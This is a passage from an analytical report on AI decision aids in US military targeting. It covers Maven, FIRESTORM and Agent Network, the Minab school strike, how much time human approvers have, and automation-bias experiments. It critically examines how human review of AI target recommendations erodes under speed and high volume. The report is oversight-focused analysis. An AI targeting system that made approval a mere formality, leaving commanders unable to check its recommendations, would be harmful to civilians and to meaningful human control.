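Maven had spread through the military by the time of Scarlet Dragon 26-1, held at Fort Bragg in December 2025. There, an artillery brigade received targeting data through Maven while it practiced loading a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, onto transport aircraft and driving it off to fire. Second Lieutenant Ryan Mitchell, a launcher platoon leader, told St Clair that the aim was "rapidly getting that information to the launcher so we can deploy and shoot faster."

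Mitchell's launcher crew carried out a decision that others had made, as the howitzer crew did at Yuma, and St Clair's article does not mention who made it. Other soldiers in the exercise tracked helicopters and drones by radar and sent the data to corps headquarters, to test whether it could give troops on the ground earlier warning. A corps imagery technician, Sean Benson, told St Clair that the exercise had no defined timelines or deliverables. Its purpose was to try ideas, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a test of whether approval works.

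Another Army project, Next Generation Command and Control, has a similar emphasis. It uses commercial technology to deliver information to commanders across all the functions of a headquarters. The aim of its AI is "to enable human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. People do not decide at machine speed, so in practice this must mean that software prepares so much beforehand that only a short human step remains. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the Army's work on future command systems, said that AI would "ultimately give commanders options". The quality of the commander's decision therefore depends heavily on how the software draws up those options.

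The Pentagon took the idea further in June 2026 with Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Three regional military commands are partners in the project, which builds on technology from Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System.

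The Department of War stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The commitment is clear on striking, but on selecting it depends on what "select" means. At Yuma, people chose where the satellites would look before Prometheus searched the images. Agent Network searches continuously, so the human part begins when an option appears on the screen. The commander selects from options that the agents have already selected from everything else in the system, and would find it hard to know what they left out.

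An intelligence security official at the department, who was not directly involved in Agent Network, told Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that many offices were starting to deploy AI agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who was also outside the project and runs a company called SINT Labs, thought the tools were fast and that the danger was a confident agent with no log of its actions and no "human who owns the call". The department promised rigorous testing during development and fielding.

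### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons for them. Prometheus and FIRESTORM did roughly the same jobs on the range at Yuma, but Maven was helping a regional headquarters run an air and missile campaign.

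Staff planned strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The software also drew on large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them presumably never approve a strike.

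Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans gave the approval, according to Particle's *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by a news aggregator. Murray gave the same kind of assurance at Yuma. Cooper's statement doesn't include the approvers' rank, what they looked at, or how often they refused. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that approval alone does not prove control.

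Most other public information comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes it at length. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had far less time to finalize each one than in earlier wars. With Maven's help, they built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours.

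Some of the people who would normally have reviewed those lists were gone. On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. In the traditional process, staff estimate the danger to civilians before the commander decides, so the cuts affected what an approver could know, though they didn't change the approval itself.

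### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

President Trump initially suggested that Iran was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, as The New York Times (2026) first reported. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error". The military had used long-outdated coordinates from another defense agency and mistaken the school for part of an adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), based on interviews with more than a dozen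 people, also described a probable intelligence error. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* likewise traced the coordinates to outdated data.

The building had once belonged to the base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a legitimate military target, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Satellite images showed that between 2013 and 2016 someone had fenced it off from the base, painted it in bright colors and put in playgrounds.

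Bloomberg reported that at least one US government analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, summarizing an earlier Bloomberg report from June 2026, also blamed flawed databases for the analyst's note going unseen. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

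News organizations have differed on what part software played. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame. House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school. Later that month, former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. According to Military Times' summary of their explanation, people had curated outdated data and fed it into Maven. Semafor also reported that reviewers who worked from the old information and did not compare current satellite photographs with earlier ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

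In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had repeatedly ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this had contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

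Bloomberg's September report went further on AI than the earlier reports. The officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and the staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. No civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Another summary of the report, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, also lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates the findings, in which AI was one of several causes.

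Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because in all of them the underlying mistake was an old intelligence record that treated a school as part of a base. Bloomberg's officials added that people trusted Maven to catch such a mistake. Their account deserves more weight on this point than that of Semafor's sources, because they had taken part in the review and spoke six months later, though the public cannot read the document that either group described. CNN's report of warnings is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Maven gave none. The two reports may concern different programs or different kinds of warning, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

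The Pentagon has also not published findings on who approved the strike or what that person knew. In early July the Associated Press found that there was still no final accounting (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An official told CNN that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but that the command wanted to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation, while officials said that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

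Central Command has since tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and point out errors that human reviewers missed.

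## How much time did the approver have?

No published account gives the time a person took to approve a target in these experiments. The Army released several figures for how long the whole process took, with approval as one step, and officials started and stopped the clock at different points.

### What the published times measure

The best-known figure is a cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire. According to C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence*, that time depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops the data made. The 20 seconds included the work of the satellite, the network and the software as well as the operator's approval, and visitors saw operators click rapidly, so the approval probably took only a few seconds.

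Murray described the same goal with a later end point. Shortly before the demonstrations, he said in a webcast covered by Breaking Defense that the Army had some success getting from satellite to "shots fired" in less than 20 seconds. Lacdan reported that the teams would try to see and hit targets in that time. That isn't possible for the 40-kilometer shot, because even if every other step took no time, the shell would have to average 2,000 meters a second, roughly double the speed at which a howitzer fires it.

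C4ISRNET made the safer claim that the process from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight. A shell that averaged 500 meters a second, probably an overestimate, would be in the air for 80 seconds. If the steps before firing took 20 seconds, an operator who spent another ten seconds looking at the satellite image would have lengthened the whole engagement by 10 percent. The Army stopped timing at the order, so its measured time would have increased by 50 percent.

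No reporter described a deadline for the approver. But Lacdan reported that Murray said the entire demonstration should take less than 20 seconds to be successful, so a pause to check the target would have counted as a failure if it pushed the total to 20 seconds or more.

Other figures from Yuma are similar but don't all describe the same thing. AFCEA reported that FIRESTORM took 32 seconds, against almost 20 minutes for earlier technologies. It described this first as the time to relay data to soldiers and later as "decision-making time". Janes (2020) likewise wrote of a "decision-making cycle" of 20 seconds. The difference matters because faster relaying doesn't reduce the approver's time to think, as a shorter decision would. Coffman told Schauer that the aim was to "increase the speed of information" between sensing a target and reaching the weapon, which supports the first reading.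 But that interval also included the approval, so we can't tell from the 32-second figure how much of the time was saved by machines and how much by the approver clicking quickly.

Murray and Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hagner wrote in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in October 2021 that a traditional call for fire took 10 to 20 minutes and one using FIRESTORM took under 30 seconds. Defense One's *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020) reported that the time until the weapon hit the target fell from 15 minutes to less than one. Under a minute is plausible for a missile from a nearby drone, but hardly for the long cannon shots.

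Richardson, who led Army Futures Command after Murray, said at CSIS that one of the older figures, 14 minutes, came from the National Training Center, where units train against a mock enemy. It was the average time from a soldier seeing that enemy to rounds landing. He said the Army "got that down to seconds" after the 2021 exercise, but didn't say how many. He was comparing units in training with an experiment that used new equipment. Much of the time in a traditional strike goes to passing reports along, so even when a strike took 14 minutes, the approver may have thought about it for less than a minute.

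In the XVIII Airborne Corps's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and a Marine missile system struck it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said in a talk covered by C4ISRNET that the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By 2024, it took less than one minute. "Digital target pass" suggests a handover of data, so the figure of less than one minute may leave out much of the human review.

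Between those two dates, in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described an exercise in which AI had reportedly cut decision-making time from as long as five hours to one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That hour and the 20 seconds at Yuma may cover different steps, but the hour is probably closer to what a careful decision took at the time, because a working headquarters has more to settle than a team on a test range.

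Alex Miller's claim from the 2024 exercise, that data reached weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than in the first Project Convergence, must describe machines alone. A hundredfold improvement on 20 seconds would be a fifth of a second, too short for anyone to read a recommendation and click. Miller also made a more modest claim to Defense One, that certain processes had gone from minutes to seconds.

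### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour gives a rough idea of how much time an approver would have. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has published how a cell would divide the work.

One person making 1,000 decisions in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. A cell of 20 people, the size the XVIII Airborne Corps used, would have 72 seconds of one person's time per target. If three people handled each target, perhaps an analyst, someone checking for friendly troops and civilians, and an approver, each would have 24 seconds. This assumes that all 20 work on targets for the full hour without stopping to talk to each other.

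Accounts of the goal differ on who would make the decisions. Probasco wrote of "firing units" making the thousand decisions, which might spread them across many people. C4ISRNET's summary of the same study said the system and soldiers would help "a commander" process them. If one commander had to approve them all, that person would have an average of 3.6 seconds for each.

The goal does include dismissed targets, and many of those could take very little time. Suppose the cell of 20 rejected 900 of the thousand after 20 seconds of one person's work on each. It would then have nine minutes of staff time for each of the remaining 100, enough to compare photographs and ask a question or two. Even in this case, the most favorable one for the goal, a commander who personally approved those 100 would have 36 seconds for each and would depend on the staff for anything that took longer.

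Most of the decisions would likely be dismissals because of ammunition shortages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that faster targeting will leave artillery units short of shells unless the Army also speeds up resupply. A brigade could not fire at 1,000 targets an hour for long. But if guns are scarce, the cell's time is best spent choosing targets well, which is a reason to spend more time on each one.

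### Waiting in line

Averages make the approver's job look easier than it would be, because targets don't arrive at even intervals. Several may appear within a few seconds and then have to wait for approval.

Suppose one approver needs 15 seconds per case on average and can therefore handle at most 240 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, arrivals are random and some decisions take much longer than others. The average wait before the approver even looks at a target is then

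wait = decision time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the fraction of the hour the approver is busy. At 120 cases an hour, *u* is one half and the average wait is 15 seconds. At 200 it is 75 seconds, and at 230 it is nearly six minutes. At 240 or more, the queue just keeps growing.

The table compares this with two ways of shortening the wait.

| Average wait before review | 120 cases an hour | 200 cases an hour | 230 cases an hour |
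|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, 15 seconds per case | 15 seconds | 75 seconds | 5 minutes 45 seconds |
| One approver, 12 seconds per case | 8 seconds | 24 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Two approvers sharing the cases, 15 seconds each | 1 second | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. For example, the waits in the first row would be half as long if every decision took exactly 15 seconds. But the general pattern is reliable. An approver who is nearly always busy creates long delays, and small changes in that person's speed change those delays a lot.

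This gives a commander an incentive to rush the approver. At 230 cases an hour, cutting a few more seconds from the software's part barely shortens a delay of almost six minutes, while cutting three seconds from the approver's time on each case removes most of it. A second approver would remove nearly all of the delay without anyone hurrying, but the software's main selling point is that it needs fewer people.

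The Yuma demonstrations could not have shown this effect because they had only a handful of targets. Operators who approved recommendations quickly there had no backlog to clear.

### More time to think, or more targets?

The Army argues that faster machines leave people more time. In a Washington Times account of robots that scouted ahead and reported back for a human decision, Coffman said the technology would give commanders "additional decision space". The argument is sound for a single target. If a launcher will stay put for ten minutes, a process that takes 20 minutes will miss it. A process that takes 20 seconds leaves more than nine minutes, and the commander can use some of that time to check the target again.

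Defense One reported in 2024 that some Russian artillery crews can target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it. If machines did their part in 20 seconds, an American commander could spend a minute checking the recommendation and still be well ahead of such a crew, provided both sides spotted each other at about the same time.

The Army had proposed that automation would give decision makers more time. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, discussed the Yuma exercise soon afterward at a meeting summarized in the National Academies' *Workshop Three, Part One*. He found the Army's data impressive, but wondered whether the changes would do so and whether people would use the extra time well.

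Hinote worried in part that if software ranks the possible actions, it has to contain the commander's intentions, and the commander would probably have to train it. Today's regional commanders spend most of their time on relations with other countries. They would instead spend much of it teaching algorithms what to do in a confusing fight. Hinote also thought it could be worth giving up some speed to see the results of one action before taking the next, and said it was dangerous to assume that faster is always better.

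At the same workshop, Richard Hallion, an adviser at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, suggested a compromise between these views. He said the lowest levels may want to get something on target immediately, and that speed there could give people higher up time to reflect. That works if somebody higher up still has a decision to make about the target, but at Yuma the approval came at the level where the Army wanted to be fastest.

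Other remarks by Army leaders, however, suggest they wanted to use the saved time to act before the enemy. Lieutenant General Charles Flynn, the Army's deputy chief of staff for operations, told Defense One in 2020 that units could not wait three hours to get a target approved through "some laborious process" because they had to stay ahead of the enemy's decisions. Murray said at the same event that seeing, deciding and acting first would be the key to winning. An army with that goal will tend to use the saved time to move on to the next target.

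The evidence from operations mostly supports that concern. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Five thousand targets over 24 hours is about one every 17 seconds. She said the process had become so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check was quietly eroding.

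*From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's summary of an excerpt from the book, describes these as targets hit. "Processed" is more likely to be right, since US forces struck little more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Hvylya also reports that a cell can now strike a target within minutes of detecting it, where this used to take hours. It quotes Cogbill, by then at Central Command, as saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good." The publicly reported time in actual operations is therefore minutes, compared with seconds in the Army's experiments, but for far more targets.

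CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is more optimistic. It argues that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of judgment, partly because users can check the labels its AI puts on objects. Whether they do depends on how many labels there are per person and on what commanders ask for.

In the Minab strike, the urgency seems to have come from the number of targets and the pace of the campaign rather than from the battlefield. The school was a fixed building, and some of the other targets, such as naval bases, had been in the same place for years, but staff were still rushed on the first day. Staff have a much better reason to hurry when a launcher is about to move.

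On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the first strikes, Admiral Cooper wrote on X that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI could turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Both statements could be true, but in the post he didn't specify how much of that time the human would have to decide.

### Murray on lawyers and drone swarms

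In two talks in 2021, Murray made the clearest public argument that people would run out of time. The first was an online event on 25 January, according to the program for CSIS's *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021). Discussing defense against a swarm of drones, Murray said a human might have to make the first decision, but "I'm just not sure that any human can keep up" after that, as quoted in Osborn's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense*. He asked how much human involvement a non-lethal decision needs. He also said that swarms made human control "not impossible, but harder", according to The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible*.

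Murray went further on 22 April, at a conference on the law of war that his command held with West Point's Lieber Institute. As a commander in Afghanistan, he had made life-and-death decisions almost every day, usually around a map board or digital display with his intelligence, operations and fire support officers. "The lawyer always got a say," he said in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, and discussing whether an action was legal usually took some time. In a war of long-range missiles, robot swarms and jammed sensors, he said, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard".

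According to *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* (2021), from AUSA, the Army's professional association, he gave several reasons for this. Events would happen at incredible speed, sensors everywhere would make it hard to hide, and groups as well as states would have very lethal weapons. Commanders would also have far more information to take in.

Murray then asked his audience to imagine a hundred or more drones flying low and jamming American sensors, so that nobody detected them until the last moment. He asked whether a person could choose which to shoot first and then make 100 separate decisions. His doubt is reasonable, because if the drones flew at 100 kilometers an hour and a radar first detected them five kilometers away, they would arrive in three minutes, which leaves 1.8 seconds per drone. Murray also asked whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was a machine.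 He pointed out that the Army already had automatic defenses, such as the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells over its bases, and an automatic mode on the Patriot air defense missile.

Murray said that for a lethal effect on another human, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process," and he thought this was well within existing policy. According to Asia Times, he added that whether the human should be in, on or off the loop was "more nuanced than just that simple question". Inside Defense reported that he fully believed there would be "nuanced cases where humans just can't keep up". He said the Army would follow the policy lawmakers set, and that now was the time to have the debate.

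The swarm is a good reason to let machines shoot at machines, but the loss of discussion at the map board also affects strikes on launchers, vehicles and buildings with people in them. Murray wanted a human to keep deciding on those strikes, though he expected the lawyer and the rest of the staff to take part much less often. Breaking Defense noted that neither he nor the speakers who followed him seemed to have an answer to that problem.

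The Army could do more of the legal work before the fighting, as it already does with its target lists and standards. A lawyer can approve a rule about enemy rocket launchers a week ahead, but can't know then whether a family will be sheltering next to one of them.

Murray also believed that AI would make decisions more accurate. He said Cold War tank gunners were considered ready for battle if they could tell friend from foe on flash cards 80 percent of the time, while algorithms on experimental platforms could reach about 98.8 percent. If both rates held at 1,000 decisions an hour, the gunner would make 200 mistakes and the algorithm 12. An approver would have to look for those 12 errors among 1,000 recommendations, with 3.6 seconds for each recommendation.

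Treating machines and people differently as targets also requires the system to tell them apart. Breaking Defense pointed out that in 2003 Patriot batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots. A rule that exempts unmanned targets from human approval would not have saved them if the batteries had misidentified their aircraft as missiles.

Officials have kept pushing for automatic defense since then. In February 2021, a Defense Department official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) said that against hundreds or thousands of drones, a system should either give its operator solutions as fast as possible or work within set parameters, and that the choice would depend on policy. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) reports that by August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey,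 who headed the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, wanted defenses that could pick the interceptor and fire without a human, provided they could first identify the threat correctly.

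## Do people accept a machine's recommendation too readily?

During the Iran war, staff had minutes to vet target lists that once took hours. With so little time, people can't fully check a machine's answer, so a lot depends on how far they trust it. Psychologists have studied this trust since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and medical staff, and very few of their experiments involved soldiers. They have found that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others.

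### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). An operator who approves a strike on a friendly truck that software has labeled a rocket launcher makes an error of commission. The Minab school strike may have involved an error of omission, since some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it did not.

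Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. An operator might keep choosing a familiar howitzer even though the software has found a battery that is closer and better supplied.

Both terms depend on the machine's accuracy as well as on what people do, so a high approval rate alone does not show bias. If the operators at Yuma accepted every recommendation and every one was right, they made no mistake. To find out whether people would notice an error, researchers have to give them some wrong recommendations.

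*Automation* compared people who had an automated decision aid with people who handled identical events without one. It found that omission errors came from having the aid, and ruled out a general tendency to be complacent. The aid also improved performance modestly when it worked properly. The Army is accepting roughly the same trade-off, with somewhat better results most of the time and a new kind of mistake when the software fails.

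### Why better software can make people less watchful

Research suggests that automation bias increases as software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A person who often sees an aid fail has a reason to keep checking it.

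How much of the job the machine does also matters. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids that automated a supervisory task to different degrees. All three improved performance and reduced workload compared with doing the task by hand. But the researchers also found signs of complacency, and people who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual work.

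Some of this lack of care is reasonable when errors are rare. Murray claimed 98.8 percent accuracy for target-recognition algorithms, which would mean 12 errors in 1,000 recommendations. An approver who caught half of those errors and wrongly refused 5 percent of the good recommendations would stop 6 bad strikes and refuse 49 good ones, so about nine refusals in ten would be mistakes.

If the same approver uses software that is right only 80 percent of the time, the software makes 200 errors. The approver stops 100 of them and refuses 40 good recommendations, so most refusals are now correct. The approver's skill hasn't changed, but with the more accurate software this person looks like a nuisance, and a commander will be tempted to ask for fewer refusals.

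That could be a bad trade, because mistakenly refusing a good target may only cause a delay, while one of the six bad strikes could kill friendly soldiers or a family. The numbers are made up, but the problem would arise with any accurate system.

### The nine-country study

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used a guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

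After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents judged ten aircraft. The first five pictures partly hid features, and the last five hid a feature entirely. Respondents had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer.

The researchers randomly described the teammate as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, respondents got no advice and could not change their answer.

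Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because people who know nothing about it might be wary and experts would know its limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. To test this, the researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1.

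With AI advice, the predicted chance that a person switched answers was 20 percent at the lowest level of AI background, peaked at 25 percent in between, and fell to 16 percent at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that automation bias is most likely among people with a moderate AI background. But the advice was right about half the time, so some people who switched were correcting a mistake.

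The fall on the right-hand side of the curve is also weaker than it looks. The fitted model adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching), where *x* is the index, so the curve peaks at *x* = 0.42. The 16 percent figure matches *x* = 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the equation gives about 19 percent. The average score was only 0.23, so most people were on the part of the curve where switching rose slightly with background.

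The averages calculated without the model peak earlier, close to the average score, and decline after about 0.31. So the rise and fall is probably real, but the evidence about experts comes from few people, because only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

An appendix to the study has better evidence on the quality of people's decisions. Horowitz and Kahn counted switches from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were corrections for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This suggests that AI background helps people choose when to take advice, which would be more useful to an army than making them generally suspicious.

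Respondents' confidence in themselves also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, while those with a perfect score did so 18 percent of the time. An approver who can do the task unaided is probably harder to mislead.

### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The course director offered a reward worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had some university education.

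Kahn and colleagues' main analysis covered the easier rounds in which the advice supposedly came from an AI, where respondents could check it against the picture and the guide. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's.

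They then used a regression to adjust for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, about twice the earlier percentages. They are higher because the regression covers only trials with wrong advice, whereas the earlier percentages also count trials with right advice, in which nobody could make this error.

The published totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, although the paper's description suggests that the researchers kept only rounds where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easy rounds with advice. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592.

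| Following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, taken as half of them | About 8% | About 18% |
| Estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of people who were right at first and then got wrong advice (rough) | About 10% | About 35% |

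The last row comes closest to showing how often a machine's recommendation leads someone to abandon a correct judgment, which is what matters for an approver. On this rough estimate, one in ten cadets who had the right answer gave it up. The estimate assumes that people's first answers were right as often in these rounds as during practice, 77 percent of the time for cadets and 52 percent for the public. Time pressure probably made first answers worse, in which case the true shares would be somewhat higher.

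### Why did the cadets do better?

The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly affected whether people followed wrong advice.

The nine-country curve doesn't explain the result either. The cadets' average AI background was 0.41, on an index with slightly different weights. The fitted curve peaks at almost exactly that value, so the model would have predicted more switching from cadets than from the public. But in the paper's summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the trials with advice and the public in 23 percent. The text gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little more than half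 as often as the public.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and tried harder. During practice, the public was right 52 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is barely better than chance. Many may have been guessing, and people have little reason to stick to a guess. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of effort.

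The two groups also differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets are future officers who expect to make such decisions, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Any of these differences could have contributed.

Cadets also switched more often when told the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and it is sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. But in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on a description of the testing, which protects people only if it is accurate.

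### Did both groups reject good advice?

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The totals make this hard to accept. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90 percent of it. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer. If three-quarters of first answers were right, as in practice, then the cadet agreed with the AI and had nothing to change in nearly 200 of the 229 cases.

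The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Leaving out the people who already agreed with the advice would give a much better estimate. As it stands, the experiment shows that cadets sometimes follow wrong advice, but it gives little evidence of how often they refuse good advice when they need it.

It also can't measure omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no advice. Respondents always answered before getting advice, and in the rounds without advice they couldn't revise their answers.

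### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

US Patriot air defense crews made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine hit Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of the general who commanded the Army's air defense center.

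The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the shootdown of a Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply, and fired, killing both men on board.

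The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The British inquiry found that this training contributed to the accident because it had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

The crew also lacked evidence that might have made them doubt the computer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the computer's criteria for recognizing a missile were too broad. Given these problems, it would be unfair to blame the shootdown on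 blind trust alone.

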